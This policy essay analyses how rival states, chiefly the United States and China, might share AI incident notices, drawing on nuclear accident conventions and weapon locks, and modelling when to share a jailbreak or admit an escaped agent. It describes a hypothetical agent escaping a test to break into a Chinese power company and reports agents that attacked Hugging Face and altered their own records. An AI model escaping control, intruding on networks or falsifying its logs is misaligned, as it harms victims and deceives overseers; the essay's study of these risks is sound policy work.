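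In autumn 2017 that network recorded a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Western accounts pointed to Russia, which denied being the source and set up a commission to investigate. Later analysis of the readings suggested the cloud came from the southern Urals, but Russia has never accepted responsibility. The levels in the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia might not have been required to notify other states even if it was the source. Monitoring let other states detect the release but gave them no way to force an explanation.

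States do use the IAEA's secure website for reporting nuclear and radiological emergencies, and the agency's *EPR Insights* records that officials valued it in real events and exercises. But the site also carries reports that the convention does not require, so its use is weak evidence that states would report a serious accident that nobody else could detect.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a disturbed person trying to fire one. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands.

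Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, and Americans also raised the subject with Soviet scientists. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States could share basic designs because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The United States withheld the codes and the details of how each lock fitted into a warhead.

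The Soviet Union had promised nothing, so there was no compliance to judge. It built its own locks, but outsiders cannot tell how much the American information helped, or whether any lock ever prevented a launch.

### Why some transfers failed

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the sharing of PALs alongside later American efforts to help Russia after the Soviet collapse, China in the 1990s and Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001 with nuclear safety and security.

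Ding argues that successful sharing depends on both a government's wish to help and the complexity of the technology. A speech can convey the idea of a simple lock. More advanced systems depend on know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which takes years of contact and trust and brings them closer to secrets that neither government wants to reveal.

American and Russian weapons scientists had that kind of contact from the early 1990s, when they began visiting each other's laboratories and working together to protect Russia's nuclear material. Similar exchanges with Chinese laboratories had barely begun when accusations of Chinese espionage ended them in the late 1990s. Washington also declined to share lock technology with China for fear of exposing American warhead designs. Pakistan received equipment and training to guard its weapons, but not advanced locks. American officials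 worried about what Pakistan might learn from the locks, and Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden off switch.

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China came late to every part of the nuclear field and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all of them. That imbalance helps explain why the Chinese case was difficult, since the stronger side has more to give away. Contact later revived, and the two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. But NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, leaving mainly meetings between experts.

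Ding's explanation fits these four cases, but they are too few to rule out simpler explanations. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and in need of help, so Washington might have succeeded there even with less contact between scientists. The spy scandal might have ended the Chinese exchanges even if the technology had been simple. The sender was the same country in all four cases, and much of the record is still secret. The cases also show only whether technology reached the rival, not whether it made anyone safer.

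AI researchers already have some of the contact that Ding considers necessary. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans working on AI safety. But most of that contact is between academics, who rarely know how a company's safeguards work.

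### Which AI safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks a state takes when it works on AI safety with a rival. The work might make AI in general more capable, including in dangerous ways, or help the rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that the two sides are trying to protect from AI attacks. It might also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

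They rate four areas of work against those risks:

| Area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computers) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
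| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Rivals can cooperate on verification with relatively little risk because they can limit it to claims that both already know about. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Cooperating on evaluations is riskier because testers use techniques that draw the best performance out of a model. Asking models to "think step by step" began as one of these techniques and is now part of how some commercial models work. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure their progress.

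The protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to disclose about one and to whom. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the history of PALs and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on incident reporting and risk management.

These ratings are based on reasoning, not measurement, and Bucknall and colleagues do not weigh the benefits of each area. They also rate protocols as safe because protocols record what both sides already know. That is true of a standard for incident reports but not of the reports themselves, which are useful only if they contain something new. A state therefore has to judge each kind of information separately.

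| Information | What the recipient could do for safety | What advantage it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an event | Look for the same problem in its own systems, and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack | Embarrass the sender, or learn where its controls are weak |
| Test methods | Check its own models for the same weakness | Get more out of its models, or measure its progress towards a dangerous ability |
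| Repairs | Block the failure without having to work out how | Sell or deploy its models sooner, or study the repair for gaps |
| Jailbreak methods | Reproduce the failure and train a classifier to stop it | Attack the sender's models, or those of the sender's allies |
| Access to a model's internals | Look for the cause of a failure and check the sender's claims about it | Copy the model, remove its safeguards or search it for further weaknesses |

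A rival gains least from a notice, which is what the agreements of 1971 and 1986 covered. PALs were a repair, and repairs to AI models can improve more than safety. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so sharing a better way to do this also improves the rival's product. A rival gains most from access to a model's internals, because it could keep a copy and no later agreement could undo that.

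### When the sender gains

A simple condition shows when a self-interested state should share. Let

- *H* be the yearly harm the sender would suffer from the rival's failure if nobody repaired it,
- *s* be the share of that harm that the information prevents,
- *A* be the cost to the sender of the advantage it gives away, and
- *C* be the cost of admitting the fault.

If the sender stays silent, it suffers *H*. If it shares, it suffers the remaining harm, (1 − *s*) × *H*, and also pays *A* and *C*. Sharing is better when

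*s* × *H* > *A* + *C*

For the early PALs, *H* was enormous because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and *A* was small because a description of a simple lock revealed little. For China in the 1990s, *H* was similar, but American officials thought *A* was much larger because the newer locks were more closely tied to the warhead's design.

The sender often finds *s* hardest to estimate. It is zero if the rival already knows about the failure, doesn't believe the warning or has no wish to act on it. The condition counts only harm to the sender, so a state could follow it exactly and still leave the rival's citizens in danger.

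### Sharing a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a hard case because the prompts that let a developer repair its model also let anyone attack an unrepaired one. Suppose an American agency finds a jailbreak that makes both American and Chinese models help with biological weapons. The values below are invented. *H* is 100, the prompts would let Chinese developers prevent 60% of the harm from their models, and the loss from admitting the fault is 5.

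| What the agency shares | *s* × *H* | *A* | *C* | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts, immediately | 60 | 80 | 5 | −25 |
| The prompts, after American developers have repaired closed models that account for all the risk | 60 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| The same, but half the risk comes from open-weight copies that nobody can repair | 60 | 44 | 5 | 11 |
| With the same open-weight copies, a general description and a classifier | 30 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

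The American repair blocks 90% of attacks, so it cuts *A* from 80 to 8. Repairing first is worthwhile even though Chinese models stay exposed in the meantime. A month's delay would lose the agency about 5 of the 60 in the first year. But if many Americans use old open-weight copies, the agency does better by keeping the prompts and sending a weaker warning.

The numbers don't include one drawback of the weaker warning. Chinese developers can check a set of prompts by trying them, but they would have to trust that an American classifier has no backdoor that lets certain requests through, and it might have one. They would probably use the description to look for the jailbreak themselves and train their own classifier instead, which takes longer and may miss some versions of the attack.

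An agreed embargo on publishing a flaw would help less between states than it does between companies. The chipmakers that kept Spectre and Meltdown secret all wanted the flaws repaired, but a state that is told about a jailbreak may have an intelligence agency that wants to use it.

### Admitting that an agent has escaped

An agent that has escaped its operator's control poses the opposite problem, because the failure is the sender's own. Suppose an American company's agent leaves its test environment and breaks into computers at a Chinese power company. China could stop the agent if it knew where to look. If China discovers the agent without having been warned, it may conclude that the United States has attacked it.

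Suppose that retaliation would cost the United States 1,000. If China discovers the agent by itself, the chance of retaliation is 10%, for an expected cost of 100. If the United States gives notice, the chance falls to 2%, for an expected cost of 20, and the advantage given away and the embarrassment together cost another 20. Let *d* be the chance that China would have discovered the agent anyway. Giving notice is better when

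100 × *d* > 20 + 20

so *d* has to exceed 40%. A government that thinks the agent will probably go unnoticed has a selfish reason to say nothing.

This is a serious weakness in any agreement that relies on notice. Fallout from a reactor drifts over other countries, and a missile launch is visible from space, so a government that hides either one is likely to be caught. AI agents leave less obvious traces, and Services Australia missed the agent on its portal. Better monitoring by potential victims would raise *d* and make honesty more attractive. A prior agreement on what a notice means could make admitting the fault less damaging. If it reduced the 20 for advantage and embarrassment to 10, the threshold would fall to 30%.

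The calculation leaves out the damage that the agent might do to the sender. An agent that can break into a Chinese power company can probably use the company's computers to attack other computers, including American ones. Including that harm strengthens the case for notifying the company, especially if only the company can shut the agent down.

The rival may also suspect that the notice is a lie, since a state that had launched a real attack could blame an escaped agent. The 1971 agreement offers a partial answer, because it requires the owner of a weapon involved in an accident to try to make it harmless. Similarly, the United States could cut the agent off from the model that runs it and tell China which computers and stolen passwords the agent had used. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give up that access. American officials could do this without revealing how the model works,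 though they would have to describe the weakness the agent used to get in.

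## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for sending each other notices of this kind. The public text of the agreement is a few sentences long, and neither government has published rules for using the channel.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

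The talks had turned to AI incidents by 20 September, when Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans wanted alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

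President Xi Jinping came to Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Chinese foreign ministry's wording, as given in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI", although the White House says both leaders agreed to use the new term.

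The difference in names probably matters little, but neither government said which systems the channel covers, which matters more. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected in July that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Neither account of the summit contains such a definition.

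In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, which would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the models. China's public summary did not list these subjects (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

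Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That promise concerns weapons and would not help with a commercial agent that escapes from a test.

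It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Two days before that meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the fact sheet. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough. It does not appear to have produced any rules for the channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders were expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which is the next obvious occasion to announce rules.

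### What the governments have not defined

| Question | What officials have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving the notifying country's own models | Whether a break-in with little damage counts, or the theft of a model |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing | Whether diplomats, technical experts or intelligence officers answer, and whether they work at night |
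| How fast must a warning go? | Bessent said it should be swift | The deadline, and whether it runs from the company's discovery or the government's |
| What must it contain? | Nothing | Whether the sender must name the company, the affected computers and the cause |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the recipient must reply, and with whom it may share the warning |
| Are jailbreaks included? | Nothing | Whether a weakness counts before anyone has misused it |

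Outside observers noticed these gaps early. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

Earlier talks give only a rough idea of who would staff the channel. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the previous AI dialogue, while China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies supported its lead agency. Bessent has led the American side in 2026, but the Treasury is not an obvious place to send a list of hacked computers outside working hours.

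A jailbreak that nobody has misused probably falls outside the channel, because it is a weakness and not an event. Officials could still stretch the term "incident" to include a jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons, because such a jailbreak would plainly threaten national security. The planned exchange on testing looks like a better place for jailbreaks, because officials could wait to share one until their own developers had fixed it.

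Bessent also seems to assume that the country responsible for an incident will make contact first. But a country that finds an unknown AI agent in its networks needs to be able to ask whose it is, and no official has said whether the channel allows that.

### An American agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose that Elm, an imaginary American company, is testing how well a new agent can attack a simulated power grid. The test starts at 6 pm on a winter Friday in California, which is 10 am on Saturday in China. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into the office network of a real Chinese power company. The table assumes that everyone responds well and that the channel works.

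| Hour | What happens | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the network | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 | The power company's staff notice an intruder using computers at an American cloud provider | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 | The staff tell the authorities that the intruder is looking for a way into the grid's control systems | Nothing | Someone may be preparing sabotage from the United States |
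| 7 | Elm's monitoring raises an alert, and an engineer shuts the agent down | Nothing | The intruder has gone quiet |
| 10 | Elm works out whose network the agent entered and phones the US government | One company's account | No change |
| 13 | American officials send a first notice | The basic facts | An American company says its agent got in and has been stopped |
| 24 | They send the addresses of the affected computers, the stolen passwords and the weakness the agent used | Most of the details | Enough to check the story against its own records |

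Shutting the agent down is the right decision, but for six hours it may make matters worse. Chinese investigators see an intruder search for the grid's controls and then go quiet, as a professional might after planting something for later use. Officials should therefore send the first notice as soon as they know the time, the victim, and that the agent has stopped. The notice should also name someone the recipient can call. Officials can report the cause later, as the convention on nuclear accidents allows.

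Before sending the notice, American officials have to check that none of their own agencies was behind the intrusion. If Washington blamed an accident and China later traced the attack to an American spy agency, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the next notice. The check may also cause a dispute inside the government, because an agency spying on the same power company would not want Chinese investigators searching the company's network and might ask for a delay. A deadline agreed beforehand would make such a request harder to grant.

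Elm's phone call at hour 10 is the least certain step, because no federal law requires it. Even if the state laws covered the break-in, California's would let Elm wait until hour 370, and New York's, once in effect, would let it wait until at least hour 82.

The company may also not know what its agents have done. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to learn that its agents were responsible. If Elm took as long, it would discover the break-in at around hour 216, and Beijing would have spent more than a week investigating what looked like an American attack on its power supply.

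If the channel accepted questions, Beijing could shorten that wait. At hour 6 it could send Washington the IP addresses the intruder was using, and US officials could ask the cloud provider which customer had rented those computers. Only a handful of American companies build agents this capable, so officials could also phone all of them within an hour or two. But asking would reveal what China had detected, and it wouldn't help a victim that, like Services Australia, had not noticed the intruder.

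### How could Beijing tell an accident from an attack?

The Chinese investigators would have some evidence of their own. An agent trying to pass a test may make thousands of rapid attempts or spend hours on files that no spy would want. But a spy can imitate this behavior, and spies now use AI agents too. Elm's records would show the agent's instructions, but China could not easily check that the records were genuine, and the agent might have altered some of them, as OpenAI's agents did.

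A full list of the computers the agent entered would be more convincing, because a real attacker would not want to give up that access. China can compare the list with its own logs, and leaving out a computer it already knows about would give China reason to doubt the disclosure.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the content and timing of a notice matter. Suppose that when Chinese officials first see the intruder, they think there is a 10% chance that it is an accident. Suppose also that after a real accident, the United States would send any of the notices below 80% of the time. How far a notice should change their minds then depends on how often a deliberate attacker would send the same one. If that share is *f*, the chance that the intrusion was an accident becomes

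(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × *f*)

| What Washington sends | *f* | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| A bare statement that it was an accident | 60% | 13% |
| Full details, after China has found the intruder and locked it out | 20% | 31% |
| Full details, before China has found the intruder | 2% | 82% |

The bare statement has little effect, because an attacker who had been caught would say the same. Full details are much less persuasive once China has locked the intruder out, since by then an attacker would lose little access by disclosing them. Notice is therefore best given early, which is also when a government is most tempted to withhold it.

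In the hour-by-hour case, China had seen the intruder by hour 6, so even a good response would leave considerable doubt. Washington could reduce the doubt afterwards by letting Chinese experts question Elm's engineers or by asking a third country to examine the test records, but either step would take time.

Distrust also affects the 10% that Chinese officials start from, and American officials would be similarly suspicious of a warning from China. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on CNBC that every AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack contradicts him. An official who shared Bessent's view might well dismiss a Chinese report of an accident as an excuse.

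### Should better domestic reporting come first?

Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the channel has a more basic problem. They write that AI companies in the two countries do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need.

Lee and Hedlin point out that the United States has no federal reporting law, and that the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of only $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. A centre that small may struggle to check a company's account of an incident within hours. Lee and Hedlin want binding rules on testing, and outside auditors whom an industry body or government agency would choose and pay.

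China has the opposite difficulty. Its government can order a company to hand over almost anything, but Lee and Hedlin say that several agencies share oversight of AI and some lack the skill to judge a leading model. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's internal records. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered an American network, officials in Beijing might first have to decide which ministry should ask the company about it. China's two-day reporting rule might not help, since it covers flaws in products rather than the actions of an agent.

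As Lee and Hedlin point out, a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. But the two countries can start using the channel before they finish their domestic reforms. A question from the victim's government could reveal a company's mistake even where no law required the company to report it. The channel might also give each government a reason to demand faster reports at home, because an official who learns of an incident from the other side will want to know why the company didn't report it.

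The proposal's supporters put more weight on regular contact. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent conflict, write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He also warned that the countries lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

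These arguments support practising before an emergency. The two sides could send each other a test message every month and rehearse an invented case twice a year. A rehearsal would show whether the person on duty could read a list of network addresses and knew whom to wake up. It would reveal very little about either country's models.

### Silence, false alarms and spying

Sceptics have reason to doubt that anyone would answer, because American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in past crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

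Regular meetings have also been vulnerable to political disputes. A 1998 agreement commits the two militaries to talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed 20 months later, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

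The military channels were working again in November 2026. The two sides held maritime safety talks in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The leaders had also agreed in September that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The meetings show that the channels can recover, but both took place while relations were fairly good, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

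The balloon case is an imperfect guide to the AI channel. Washington was calling about China's own balloon, and a Chinese minister who answered would have had to explain it. In the Elm case, the American caller has information that China badly wants, which is a good reason to answer. The record is a stronger warning about cases where the government responsible for an incident has to admit it or answer a question about it. The designers could reduce the risk of unanswered calls by using written messages, which arrive even if nobody picks up the phone.

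The dispute over chips could also disrupt the AI incident channel. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments could promise to keep the incident channel open even if they suspend the dialogue. Nothing would enforce that promise, but a government that broke it would also lose warnings about its own networks.

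OpenAI notified over 100 organisations after searching its records for break-ins. If a similar search found traces of agents in 100 Chinese networks and each prompted an urgent message, officials could miss the one about a power station. The governments could reserve the emergency channel for incidents that are still under way or that involve essential services, and exchange a monthly list of the rest. They should also let either side withdraw a false alarm without penalty, or officials will wait until they are certain before sending a warning.

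Each side might also use the channel to gather intelligence. A follow-up question from Beijing about one computer would suggest that the computer is important. The weakness the agent used may exist in the same software elsewhere, so a full notice could give Chinese intelligence a way into other countries' networks. American agencies could do the same with a Chinese notice. The sender should therefore tell the software's maker at the same time, so it can start work on a patch, and limit the notice to what the victim needs to close the hole and verify the sender's account.

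Some officials are wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that cooperation might start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. An incident notice would stay within both limits, since it commits the recipient to nothing and can leave out how the model works.

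### What allies and scientists can share

Allied governments already exchange more than the United States and China are discussing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Members have tested the same models side by side to learn why their results differ. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These testers can show each other a jailbreak because neither government expects the other to use it against its companies.

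That exchange is good at finding weaknesses before a release, but its members did not design it for emergencies. It also depends on companies, which can give a model to one institute and not another. It could not have helped in the Elm case because the victim's government is not a member. An allied institute might still be useful as the third party that examines Elm's records, if it came from a country that Beijing trusted more than it trusts the United States.

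Scientists from China and the West also meet without their governments. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, senior researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China have drafted joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed a list of things no AI system should do, including copying itself without human approval and carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Officials could start from that list when defining an incident.

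Lee and Hedlin suggest another unofficial starting point, a framework that the Chinese developer Z.ai is working on with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It sorts models into those safe to publish in full, those that need a staged release or restricted access, and those whose release should wait for a review. Because it covers decisions made before release, it would not help a duty officer respond to an escaped agent, but it could help the two countries agree on which models the channel covers. Unofficial groups can keep working on definitions when official talks stop, but they have no right to see a company's records and so could not supply the facts for a warning.
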